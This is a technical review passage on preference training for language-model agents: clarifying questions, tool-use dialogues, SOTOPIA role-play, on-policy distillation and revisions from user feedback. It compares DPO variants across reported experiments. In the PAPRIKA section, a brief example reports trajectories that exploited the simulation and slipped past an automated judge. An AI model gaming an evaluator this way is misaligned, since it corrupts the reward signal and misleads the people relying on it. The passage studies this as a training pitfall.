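Fixed outside pairs also worked much better on AmbigSQL than on PACIFIC. With 50 conversations, DPO on the Claude pairs produced the right result in 41.2% of the conversations where the model had asked a question, compared with 38.1% for ACT. The choice of outside models matters too. In Chen, Sun and colleagues' 2024 version of *Learning to Clarify*, DPO on pairs from Gemini Ultra and Gemini Pro scored 62.5 for final answers on PACIFIC with 250 conversations, nearly matching SFT and far above both DPO baselines in the table.

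### What the ablations show about the chosen side

The ablations remove parts of ACT and retrain the model on 50 PACIFIC conversations.

| Version | Action | Final answer | Answer after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, for comparison | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| Random actions on both sides | 63.2 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
| Fixed initial pairs, no sampling from the policy | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| Sampling, but no simulated continuation | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
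| Full ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

With fixed pairs, the dataset's turn is always chosen and Gemini Ultra's turn is always rejected. Training on these pairs improved the choice of action by 5.8 points over SFT but made the answers worse by 2.2 points overall and by 3.0 points after a clarifying question. Likelihood displacement could cause this pattern, but Chen and colleagues did not report the probabilities that would confirm it.

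The content of the fixed pairs suggests another explanation. The rejected turn always takes the wrong action, so the pairs compare correct answers only with unnecessary questions, never with incorrect answers. The model can therefore reduce the loss by learning when to answer, without getting better at answering.

Sampling from the policy raised the action score by 6.6 points and the after-asking score by 9.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that Gemini Ultra's mistakes are unlike anything the policy would write, and add in the 2024 version that this may make the pairs too "easy". This explanation supports using the policy's own mistakes on the rejected side, as ETO and Agentic-DPO do, but it is not a reason to remove human-written text from the chosen side.

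Adding simulated continuations raised the after-asking score by another 7.1 points. This step affects the chosen side more directly, because a full successful conversation by the policy can replace a single turn from the dataset. But it also adds failed continuations to the rejected side and extends training to what the policy does after the user replies. Any of these changes could explain the gain.

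To separate them, one could keep the sampling and simulation but use the dataset's own full exchange as the chosen side even when the policy succeeded, including the clarifying question, the user's reply and the correct answer. If the after-asking score stayed near 57, the origin of the chosen text would matter little, whereas a fall towards 50 would mean that self-generated successes account for much of the gain. Testing outside conversations against self-generated ones requires changing only the chosen side, and none of Chen and colleagues' ablations does that.

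Even that experiment might show only a small difference on PACIFIC. Chen and colleagues point out that many answers are short arithmetic expressions, so a successful response from the policy may be identical to the one in the dataset, in which case replacing the chosen side changes nothing. The source of the chosen response would matter more in open-ended conversations, where two good replies can be worded very differently.

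The random-action ablation is also hard to interpret. It randomises the action on both sides, so some pairs reward the wrong action and others have the same action on each side. The poor result shows that the labels carry useful information, but not that every pair needs to contrast two actions.

### What the demonstrations still provide

ACT can replace a human demonstration's wording with the policy's own, but it still uses the demonstration to decide what counts as success. The dataset's turn determines whether the policy should ask or answer, and the rest of the conversation supplies the correct answer and the simulated user's goal.

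The action labels are easy to obtain. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given no examples, agreed with the human labels on 98.5% of PACIFIC turns. With 50 conversations, training on its labels gave an action score of 80.1 and an after-asking score of 54.7, compared with 82.2 and 57.2 for human labels. But this task only involves recognising whether an existing turn is a question, so it does not show whether the person was right to ask it.

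That judgment is often uncertain. Agreement between annotators was only 0.26 on Abg-CoQA, compared with 0.62 on PACIFIC. ACT's final answers on Abg-CoQA were closer to the correct ones than SFT's at all three data sizes, but its choice of action was slightly worse with 100 and 250 conversations. When people disagree about which requests are ambiguous, a lower action score may not mean worse behaviour.

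The check on final answers can also reject a correct conversation. In one PACIFIC example, the passage gives a company's net loss as $9.8 million and the table gives it as 9,819, evidently in thousands. The ACT model asked which year the user meant and then gave the figure from the table. The evaluation marked this answer wrong because the dataset's answer came from the passage. A similar mismatch during training could place a correct conversation on the rejected side.

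The simulated user is a more serious limitation. For PACIFIC and Abg-CoQA, Gemini Ultra summarises what the user wants, then uses the summary to reply. For AmbigSQL, it receives the correct database query and restates the request clearly. Even a vague clarifying question can therefore get the policy everything it needs, so training may reward asking without improving the questions. The evaluation uses the same kind of simulated user, so ACT's scores do not show how well the model would do with people who give partial or confusing replies.

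### Building both sides from outside dialogues

In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) address a similar problem without sampling either side of each preference pair from the policy. They train tool-using assistants to recognise when a request lacks necessary information or when no available tool can fulfil it.

They start with existing dialogues in which the user's first message contains all the information the tool needs. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites that message to omit some of it and adds an exchange in which the assistant asks for what is missing. To create requests that the assistant should decline, they remove the relevant tool from the list of available tools. They pair each request with a dialogue that suits it and one that suits a different kind of request.

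| Request | Chosen dialogue | Rejected dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Contains all the information | Calls the tool immediately | Asks for information first, or declines |
| Lacks some information | Asks for it, then calls the tool | Calls the tool without asking, or declines |
| Needs an unavailable tool | Declines | Tries to call the tool, with or without asking first |

This produced 16,794 pairs. Asking for information is correct in some pairs and wrong in others, as is calling a tool immediately. Both sides come from the same pool of dialogues, so the policy cannot reduce the loss just by learning an expert's style. However, the rejected dialogues may not be mistakes the policy would make.

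Jung and colleagues also trained on only the chosen dialogues, a control missing from the Agentic-DPO experiments. The table gives accuracy in percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a Korean benchmark.

| Training | Calling the right tool | Asking for missing information | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 84.3 | 63.9 | 82.6 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen dialogues | 45.7 | 80.6 | 91.3 |
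| SFT, then plain DPO | 85.7 | 80.6 | 87.0 |
| SFT, then DiaTool-DPO | 85.7 | 91.7 | 91.3 |

Training on the chosen dialogues alone taught the model to ask for missing information, but nearly halved its accuracy at calling tools. Plain DPO scored the same on asking without that loss. The rejected dialogues therefore helped the model learn when each action was appropriate, even though it had not written them.

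DiaTool-DPO changes the loss in two ways. It normalises the weights on each side so that longer dialogues do not count more, and subtracts a fixed amount from the margin so that training acts on pairs for longer. The evidence for these additions is weak. The scores for asking are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests a test of 36 items, so the 11-point gain over plain DPO would amount to four more correct responses in a single run. The benchmark also supplies the correct earlier turns, so it does not test whether the assistant can recover from its own mistakes.

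### Dropping the human-written turns

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025), co-written by ACT's first author, fine-tunes a policy on its own highest-reward conversations with a simulated user. It uses no human-written turns as training targets, and the training data has no rejected side.

They object that earlier work, including ACT, treats a clarifying question as the right response to every ambiguous request. Sometimes a user would prefer a quick guess or a reply that covers several meanings. Their reward makes this trade-off explicit:

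$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions asked} - \beta \times \text{words in the answer}$$

Accuracy ranges from 0 to 100, and the policy is given the penalties $\alpha$ and $\beta$ before it responds. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. Guessing gives an average accuracy of 50, and asking one question raises it to 90. Ignoring answer length, the reward for asking is 70 when $\alpha$ is 20 but 40 when $\alpha$ is 50, so guessing is better in the second case.

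A single conversation can be misleading, because a lucky guess gets full accuracy without the penalty for asking a question. Berant and colleagues therefore average the reward for each sequence of actions over all the possible meanings, choose the best sequence, and train only on conversations that follow it. ACT avoids lucky guesses by rejecting any direct answer to a request labelled as ambiguous. The newer method doesn't need that label, but it still needs a dataset that lists each request's possible meanings and the correct answer for each.

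## Chosen conversations from a stronger model compared with the model's own

Ma and colleagues changed who wrote the chosen side while keeping the same loss, an experiment missing from the work on ACT. They trained one version of an agent on its own improved conversations and another on conversations by GPT-4-turbo, the stronger model the agent had originally learned to imitate. The agent learned more from its own conversations, even though GPT-4-turbo's scored higher.

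### Building the pairs

SOTOPIA's role-plays include negotiation, competition and cooperation. In one, the agent must persuade an acquaintance to go camping, but the acquaintance wants to spend the weekend in the city. Besides the goal score out of 10, GPT-4o rates each conversation's effect on the relationship from −5 to 5.

Ma and colleagues created a starting agent by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on conversations that GPT-4-turbo had with itself and with GPT-4o in 100 scenarios. This agent then talked to a copy of itself and to GPT-4o in 310 new scenarios. Conversations with a goal score below 7 became candidates for the rejected side.

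In the camping example, the acquaintance objects and the agent unconvincingly suggests a nearby campsite. GPT-4o marks this suggestion as the mistake. In the best of five new continuations from just before the suggestion, the agent agrees to a day in the park and proposes one night of camping to see if the acquaintance likes it. This continuation gets a goal score of 6.

The loss compares short segments, which in 89% of the 1,019 pairs contain three messages, two from the agent and one from its partner. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs by hand and on average judged GPT-4o's choice of mistake clearly right in 68% of them and wrong in 5%. The rest were ambiguous, usually because the choice was reasonable but might not have been the best one.

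### Changing who writes the chosen side

For the comparison, the researchers replaced the agent with GPT-4-turbo, had it talk to the imitation-trained agent, and again sampled five times. The table shows the scores after training on each kind of pair. In self-chat, the trained agent talks to a copy of itself.

| Author of the chosen side | Partner in the training conversations | Self-chat: goal | Self-chat: relationship | With GPT-4o: goal | With GPT-4o: relationship |
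|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 7.81 | 3.05 | 7.53 | 2.78 |
| GPT-4-turbo | The agent | 8.11 | 3.35 | 7.90 | 3.01 |
| The agent | The agent | 8.42 | 3.56 | 7.96 | 3.09 |
| The agent | GPT-4o | 8.09 | 3.47 | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| The agent | Both | 8.56 | 3.69 | 8.13 | 3.16 |

The second and third rows differ in who wrote the chosen side. In self-chat, GPT-4-turbo's text raised the goal score by 0.30, about half the 0.61 gained from the agent's own text. Against GPT-4o, the gains were closer, at 0.37 from GPT-4-turbo's text and 0.43 from the agent's own.

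Self-chat is harder to interpret because training changes both speakers. An agent that becomes more accommodating makes its copy's goal easier to reach, which raises the score even if neither persuades better. The imitation stage raised the self-chat goal score from 7.24 to 7.81 but lowered the score against GPT-4o from 7.70 to 7.53, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the agent becoming easier to persuade.

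The difference of 0.06 with GPT-4o as the partner is probably too small to distinguish from chance. Ma and colleagues tested each model once, on 450 tasks in self-chat and 900 with another partner. If individual goal scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 0.13 in self-chat and 0.09 with GPT-4o. The self-chat difference of 0.31 would then be a little over two standard errors, not counting variation between training runs.

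Changing the partner lowered the self-chat goal score about as much as changing the author. When the agent wrote the chosen side but GPT-4o was its partner during data collection, the score was 8.09, almost the same as with GPT-4-turbo's text. The two sets of conversations may also have differed in their failures and number of pairs. Still, the score can evidently drop by 0.3 without any outside text on the chosen side.

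Ma and colleagues repeated their main comparison of methods with a Mistral model, but not the test that changed who wrote the chosen conversations. The evidence on authorship therefore comes from one model on one benchmark. *CroCo* (2026) found a difference in the same direction for single replies, though there the outside model generated both the chosen and the rejected replies.

### Why better-rated conversations might teach less

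Ma and colleagues found that during training on GPT-4-turbo's text, the chosen segments had a markedly lower probability than the rejected ones. The gap was much larger than with self-sampled pairs, and they suggest it may explain the weaker result.

The loss ignores any initial gap in probability between the two sides, but an improbable chosen side could still weaken training in the ways described earlier. The probability taken from the failure could go to responses other than the chosen one, or the pair's weight could shrink too early.

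The observation is only a correlation, because changing the author also changed the strategies, the wording and probably the partner's replies. Having the agent rewrite GPT-4-turbo's messages in its own words, while keeping their content, could help separate these factors. If training on the rewritten messages gave a self-chat score near 8.4, the likely cause would be unfamiliar wording, whereas a score near 8.1 would suggest the content was responsible. Another useful test would be to add an SFT anchor, which the loss in this experiment lacks.

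Another explanation is that the agent could not follow up on GPT-4-turbo's moves. GPT-4-turbo's ratings reflect how well it handled the rest of the conversation, but the loss usually covers only two of its messages. A bold proposal that works for a skilled negotiator might fail for an agent that cannot answer the next objection.

In *Teacher–Student Gaps Are Not Enough*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in WebShop and ScienceWorld. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter one as the student. At selected points in the student's attempts, they compared the student's action with the teacher's by letting the student finish the task after each, with five matched trials per decision.

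Among the decisions where the two models differed most, the teacher's action turned failure into success in 8.8% of cases and success into failure in 10.8%. In 20.6% of these decisions, the teacher often completed the task when it continued from its own action, but the student rarely did when it continued from that same action.

This suggests a better way to choose outside text for SOTOPIA. GPT-4-turbo could write the two-message segment, and the agent could then finish the conversation. Keeping only the segments after which the agent scored well would remove moves that only the stronger model can exploit.

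The earlier imitation training could have affected the comparison in either direction. It made GPT-4-turbo's style more familiar, so the agent might assign even lower probability to text from a new source. It may also have taught the agent most of what it could easily learn from GPT-4-turbo, which scored 7.92 against GPT-4o, only 0.02 above the agent trained on its text. The agent might have learned more from a stronger or different expert.

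### The ETO baseline has no expert text in its pairs

Ma and colleagues also compare their method with ETO, but in their version of ETO, both the chosen and rejected conversations come from the agent itself. They keep the failed conversations and have the agent restart each one five times from the opening line. This baseline's lower self-chat score, 8.29 compared with 8.56 for their segment-based method, is therefore not evidence against expert demonstrations.

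The baseline shows that higher-rated chosen conversations can be less useful for training, even when the same model writes them. The best of five conversations restarted from the beginning had an average goal score of 8.78, compared with 8.62 for the best of five continued from the mistake. Training on the restarted conversations still produced the weaker agent, perhaps because those pairs also penalised turns unrelated to the failure.

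Training the agent only to imitate its own better conversations, with no rejected side, gave a self-chat goal score of 7.76, slightly below the starting 7.81. The gain from self-sampled pairs therefore comes from the comparison with failures. Ma and colleagues did not test imitation alone on GPT-4-turbo's new conversations, where the agent might have had more to learn.

Training on self-sampled pairs also collapsed when the rejected segment had three messages and the chosen one had one, or five and three, leaving the agent unable to hold a normal conversation. With the lengths reversed, training did not collapse, and the agent scored 7.77 and 8.07. Ma and colleagues attribute the harm to the normalising constant, which no longer cancels when the lengths differ. Likelihood displacement could explain why training collapsed only when the rejected segment was longer, since more rejected text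 tends to produce a larger total gradient.

### PAPRIKA's self-sampled trajectories

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar et al.) introduces PAPRIKA, which uses preference pairs sampled from the model itself on a wider range of tasks. Its ten task groups include twenty questions, Wordle, Minesweeper, murder mysteries and customer service. All of them require the agent to gather information over several turns before it can succeed.

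The policy is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no initial training on expert solutions. It attempts each task 20 times, or 100 times for the code-breaking game Mastermind, where it rarely succeeds. To vary the attempts, the researchers sample at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. To keep the text coherent, they exclude any token less than 30% as likely as the top token.

Each pair matches the fastest successful attempt with a randomly chosen worse one, because always choosing the worst attempt gave less variety and lower performance. This produced 5,260 pairs. Before using them, Tajwar and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 17,181 of its successful trajectories.

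They take two precautions against likelihood displacement. One is to use a single pair per task, since they observed more displacement with several pairs from the same task. The other is an SFT anchor with a strength of 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{1}{N_w}\log \pi_\theta(\text{chosen trajectory})$$

Here $N_w$ is the number of tokens the agent wrote in the chosen trajectory, and the probability covers only those tokens.

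Averaging over tokens makes the anchor much weaker than its strength of 1 suggests. For a chosen trajectory of 1,000 tokens and a beta of 0.1, the chosen text loses probability at the start of training if the inner product of the chosen and rejected gradients exceeds 1.02 times the squared norm of the chosen gradient. Without an anchor, that factor would be 1. With the anchor, it rises to about 5 by the time the margin reaches 6.

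Training raised the success rate by 47% of its original value, averaged across the ten groups. Preference training improved on SFT alone in all four groups where the researchers compared them. The skills also transferred to new tasks. In one group, the agent tries several buttons with random rewards and then has to identify the best one. Training on the other nine groups raised the agent's success rate on this group from 42.25% to 62.25%.

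Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. For example, MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, went from 46.7 to 46.2, and IFEval, which tests instruction following, went from 84.4 to 85.4.

These results show that a policy can improve on long tasks without text from an outside author, but not that its own text works better than an expert's, because Tajwar and colleagues did not train on expert solutions to the same tasks. When they fine-tuned the original model on 100,000 conversations between people and GPT-4, its performance fell in every group. Those conversations were ordinary chats rather than solutions to the tasks, so the drop is weak evidence about expert demonstrations.

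Expert solutions could help most where the policy never succeeds. Even with 100 attempts per task, it solved only 38.9% of the Mastermind training tasks at least once. The other 61.1% therefore produced no preference pairs.

Choosing trajectories by their outcome can also reward false successes. In four of the groups, GPT-4o-mini plays the other party and a separate judge checks the result. Tajwar and colleagues inspected 200 successful trajectories from these groups and found three that exploited the simulation. In a city-guessing game, for instance, GPT-4o-mini revealed the answer after a wrong guess and the judge missed it.

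### Having the stronger model score the policy's own text

On-policy distillation uses a stronger model, the teacher, to score text that the policy generates. In its simplest form, each token's reward is the teacher's log-probability for it minus the policy's. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* described an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60% on a mathematics competition after SFT on 400,000 examples. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. Reaching that score through more SFT would have taken an estimated 9 to 30 times as much compute. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use the method.

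Long tasks make the teacher's scores less reliable. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that the teacher's perplexity on the student's text rises from turn to turn, as the student's mistakes lead to situations unfamiliar to the teacher. They therefore let the teacher write whole turns early in training and gradually reduced its share to zero. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student, this raised the average success rate on three benchmarks from 16.1% to 19.9%, whereas keeping the teacher's share fixed at 75% lowered it from 16.1% to 14.8%.

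Zhang and colleagues instead kept all the training text from the student and gave extra weight to turns where the teacher's action changed the student's failure into a success. The student's success rate on WebShop was 45.7%, compared with 35.0% when turns were given extra weight without checking the outcome and 28.0% for ordinary on-policy distillation. All these methods need a teacher that can assign probabilities to text it didn't write, so the teacher cannot be a human expert.

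## Failed turns rewritten from user feedback

Chatbot users rarely write demonstrations, but they often tell the model what was wrong with its last reply. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, turn these complaints into preference pairs. The model uses the complaint to revise its failed reply, and is then trained to prefer the revision to the original given only the conversation before the complaint. They call the approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), although this version runs DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

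### From a complaint to a pair

1. Find a user message that retries the previous request and states or implies what was wrong with the reply.
2. Show the model the conversation, its failed reply and this follow-up, and have it revise the reply.
3. Mark the revision as chosen and the failed reply as rejected.
4. Train on the pair with DPO, giving the model only the conversation before the failed reply and a short persona of the user.

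A language model infers the persona from the user's past messages, as a list of up to five points about how the user likes the assistant to respond. Under the instructions, the revision must not mention the feedback and should be of similar length unless the user wants a longer reply. It must also stay within safety guidelines, even if the user pushes against them.

A user asked ChatGPT for a 2,000-word essay on political ideologies. The essay was about 9,400 characters long, or roughly 1,500 words, and the user replied "i said 2000 + word". RLHI would turn this exchange into the following pair.

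| Part of the pair | Content |
|---|---|
| What the model sees | The essay request and the user's persona |
| Chosen | A revised essay of more than 2,000 words |
| Rejected | The essay that was too short |

The complaint appears nowhere in the pair, so the model has to learn to write the full length the first time.

### The same author with more information

Let $x$ be the conversation before the failed reply $y^-$, let $o$ be the follow-up and let $p$ be the persona. The model draws the revision $y^+$ from one distribution, but training raises its probability under another:

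$$y^+ \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y^-, o), \qquad \text{training uses } \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, p)$$

The model being trained wrote the revision, so it is self-sampled. But the model may assign it a low probability once the user's follow-up is removed from the context, which would make it resemble off-policy text.

A reply rewritten from user feedback becomes less probable when the feedback is removed, by an amount that depends on how much the feedback changed the reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. The better reply differs only in stopping after the first word. If the model stops there with probability 0.05 without the objection and 0.9 with it,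 removing the objection lowers the short reply's log-probability by only 2.9. An expert's unfamiliar wording could lower the log-probability far more.

If the model keeps most of its first draft, the chosen and rejected responses will be nearly identical. Yuan and colleagues found displacement in such pairs, so it is also a risk here, and RLHI's loss has no SFT term to prevent it.

### What the model can anticipate and what it must guess

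The complaint about the essay added no new information, because the request already contained the word count, but some complaints do. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only later says that it should be vegan. The prompt in the resulting pair is a plain request for pasta, so a model trained on it learns to prefer the vegan recipe without any mention of the requirement.

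Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece of negative feedback in real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It classified only 47.9% of the feedback that way. A human annotator checked 165 of the classifications and agreed with 86.1% of them.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove what happens when a student imitates a teacher that can see something the student cannot. Applied to follow-ups, the best the student can do is

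$$p^*(y \mid x) = \sum_o P(o \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, o)$$

The student's best policy averages the teacher's reply probabilities over the possible follow-ups, weighted by how likely each follow-up is. If one in five follow-ups asks for a vegan version, this policy gives a fifth of its probability to the vegan replies. It is also at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average, and more training can't remove the remaining error.

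Their result covers a loss that matches whole distributions, but DPO on complaint pairs could do worse than average. Suppose 100 people ask for a pasta recipe, 95 are happy and leave, and five come back asking for a vegan one. The data then contain five pairs in which the vegan recipe beats the ordinary one and none in which it loses, so DPO gets no signal that most people liked the first answer. In the conversations Jin, Xu and colleagues used, only 1.25% of user messages expressed satisfaction, because people tend to stop writing once they have what they need.

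A persona can let the model infer what the user wants instead of guessing. For example, the model has a reason to give a vegan recipe if the persona describes a user who avoids animal products. But a persona helps only with lasting preferences, and it may make the training task too easy if it is based on the same conversation and already contains the complaint.

A model can also learn a writing style that only makes sense with the hidden information. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write 800 correct solutions to mathematics problems while it could see a worked solution, and another 800 while it could not. Fine-tuning the model on the first set cut its score on the AIME 2024 competition from 54.8 to 20.2, while fine-tuning on the second set cut it only to 51.0. When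 the model could see a solution, it wrote short, confident answers that left out the doubting and checking it needed when working alone.

This experiment used SFT, and a full solution reveals much more than a complaint does. When the researchers showed the model only a brief solution without its reasoning, it again expressed nearly as much doubt as it did unaided. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this line of research, likewise distinguishes error feedback, which is partial, from full solutions. It also reports that the same hidden information can harm reasoning models but help ordinary instruction-tuned models, which are the kind RLHI trains.

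### The conversations and the regenerated replies

The conversations come from WildChat, a collection of more than a million exchanges between the public and ChatGPT. Jin, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the user messages:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Retry with feedback | 26.5% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.8% |
| Positive feedback | 1.3% |

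After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were retries with feedback, but the category is broad. One example is a user who asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, and then asks how its social classes see the practice. The second message looks more like a follow-up question than a complaint. Revising the first answer to include social class would train the model to answer a question the user hadn't asked yet.

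To avoid training a Llama model on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept only the user messages and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write new assistant replies. The same model wrote the revisions and was the starting point for the policy, so it generated both sides of each pair. But the users were complaining about ChatGPT's replies, and their complaints may not apply to Llama's. Llama's essay might already be long enough, for example, or might have a different fault that the follow-up doesn't mention.

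### Why filtering matters so much

Jin, Xu and colleagues keep only English-speaking users with 3 to 100 conversations and meaningful feedback. They then filter the pairs with Athene-RM-8B, a reward model that scores each reply given the conversation and the persona. The revision must score at least as high as the original, and the two scores can differ by at most 1. The original must also be long and not too poor. They explain that large score gaps often come from vague prompts that allow several interpretations, so limiting the gap should remove some of the pairs that would teach a model to guess. A drawback of the minimum length is that it would exclude a short failed reply like the one about water.

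With these filters, training on guided revisions raised the user evaluation score by 23.4 points and standard benchmark scores by 17.7. Without the quality filters, the gains were 2.5 and 3.3. These figures differ somewhat from the paper's main results, but the effect of the quality filters is too large for that to matter.

One reason is that small models often fail to fix the problem even when a user points it out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise replies from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model resolved the issue in 53% of cases with feedback and 26% without. These figures are rough because the automatic judge agreed only weakly with human annotators on this data. Smaller models also did worse in *WildFeedback* (2024), where over 70% of the preferred replies written by GPT-4 matched what the user had asked for, but only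 about 50% of those written by smaller policy models did. *WildFeedback* also discarded the mismatches.

The filter also discards good revisions, because the reward model isn't given the user's complaint. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini revise failed replies using the user's feedback. A reward model scored the revision higher than the original in 89% of cases when given the user's follow-up, but in only 61% without it. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests with planted errors, Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions and picked the correct one 67.6% of the time when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error.

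RLHI's filter therefore favours rewrites that look better even without the user's follow-up. It will tend to keep the full-length essay and drop the vegan recipe, unless the persona includes the diet. This prevents the model from learning some bad guesses, but also discards corrections that only the user could have supplied.

Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the model's original reply, without revision or filtering, and compute each token's probability twice, with and without the user's follow-up in view. Training reinforces the tokens that the follow-up makes more likely and discourages those it makes less likely. If the user changes the subject, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing. Training on a random, unfiltered sample of WildChat raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of single-turn instructions, from 49.3%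 to 50.7%. Training on a selection of feedback-rich conversations raised it to 51.9%. The method is more tolerant of noise, but its gains are small, and it still trains the model towards replies that depend on what the user had not yet said.

### Guided revisions against fresh attempts

RLHI includes a control that isolates the effect of the feedback. The model answers the same request again without seeing its first reply or the user's follow-up, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Both the chosen and rejected responses are then ordinary samples from the model.

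For the user evaluation, Jin, Xu and colleagues held out the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. They gave OpenAI's o3 a persona drawn from the user's earlier conversations and had it choose between the trained model's reply and ChatGPT's original one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won. "Overall" is a separate judgment of which reply the user would prefer.

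| Chosen side | Personalisation | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Fresh attempt, no feedback | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Revision guided by feedback | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |

Fresh attempts account for 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained, and feedback adds the other 5.7. Most of the improvement is therefore possible without feedback, using pairs of the model's own replies and a reward model to check them. If the held-out conversations are about as long as the WildChat average, each score is based on about 1,300 comparisons, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 points. The effect of feedback is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

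Guided revisions had a larger lead over fresh attempts on first requests (57.0 to 47.2) than on later messages (49.9 to 45.9). We would expect this if the model had learned to anticipate follow-ups, because users have left the most unsaid at the first request. The evaluation doesn't show whether the model anticipated them correctly, since o3 judges on behalf of an imagined user, without access to the real user's next message.

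Pairs from 1,268 users also produced a better model than the same number of pairs from ten users. This suggests that much of what the model learns is preferences that many users share, although the pairs from ten users may simply cover fewer topics.

Ten people each judged 50 turns and preferred the model trained on guided revisions over the original Llama model 72.6% of the time.

### Revisions without a rejected side

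Jin, Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the chosen revisions alone. This SFT version did worse than DPO on both the user evaluation and the standard benchmarks. Imitation training that left out failures also did worse in the experiments with ETO and SOTOPIA.

Liu, Zhang and Choi found a more worrying result with SFT. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote either after seeing the user's feedback or from scratch. These scores are for WildChat requests that had drawn negative feedback.

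| Model and training text | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Vicuna, with feedback | 6.86 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, from scratch | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Mistral, with feedback | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Feedback improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. With data from a second source, LMSYS, feedback again hurt on WildBench, and its benefit on MT-Bench was smaller and less consistent. The researchers suggest that learning to infer unspoken wishes makes a model follow explicit instructions less closely, as one would expect from training on guesses. RLHI's better results may come partly from its filters, its rejected responses or its use of the policy's own revisions, but no experiment here separates their effects.

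### Pointing out errors in mathematics

No open dataset of real users correcting a model's reasoning was available, so Jin, Xu and colleagues simulated one. They took 10,000 wrong solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step of a model's solution as right or wrong. A simulated user pointed to the first bad step with a remark such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Llama then revised the solution, and the revision became the chosen side of the preference pair.

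Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Accuracy also rose outside mathematics, from 26.3% to 33.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When a remark only locates an error, the model has to find the correction itself, so its revision relies much less on hidden information than a solution written from an answer key does.

Unlike in the conversational pairs, the failed solutions here came with the dataset, and Llama wrote only the revisions. So training could lower the loss partly by teaching Llama to prefer its own style of solution to another model's. The only baseline is the untrained model, so the result doesn't show how much the simulated user's remarks contributed. Those remarks were also more reliable than most real complaints, because they came from human labels.

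### Ranking the model's own samples

RLHI's second method doesn't require a follow-up message from the user. The model writes 64 replies to each request, the reward model scores them using the user's persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a pair. A variant scores the replies without the persona. AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates adjusted for length, and Arena-Hard is a set of difficult single-turn requests.

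| Method | User evaluation, overall | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Fresh attempt, no feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Revision guided by feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Best of 64, scored with persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |
| Best of 64, scored without persona | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |

The gap of more than 40 points on AlpacaEval 2 combines any effect of using self-sampled text instead of hindsight revisions with the effects of other differences between the methods. The ranking method used a curated pool of high-quality prompts, while the revisions used WildChat requests that had drawn complaints. The ranking method also trained online, generating new pairs as the policy changed, while the set of revisions was fixed. Its reward model chose the best of 64 replies instead of accepting or rejecting a single revision, so its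 scores influenced the policy much more strongly.

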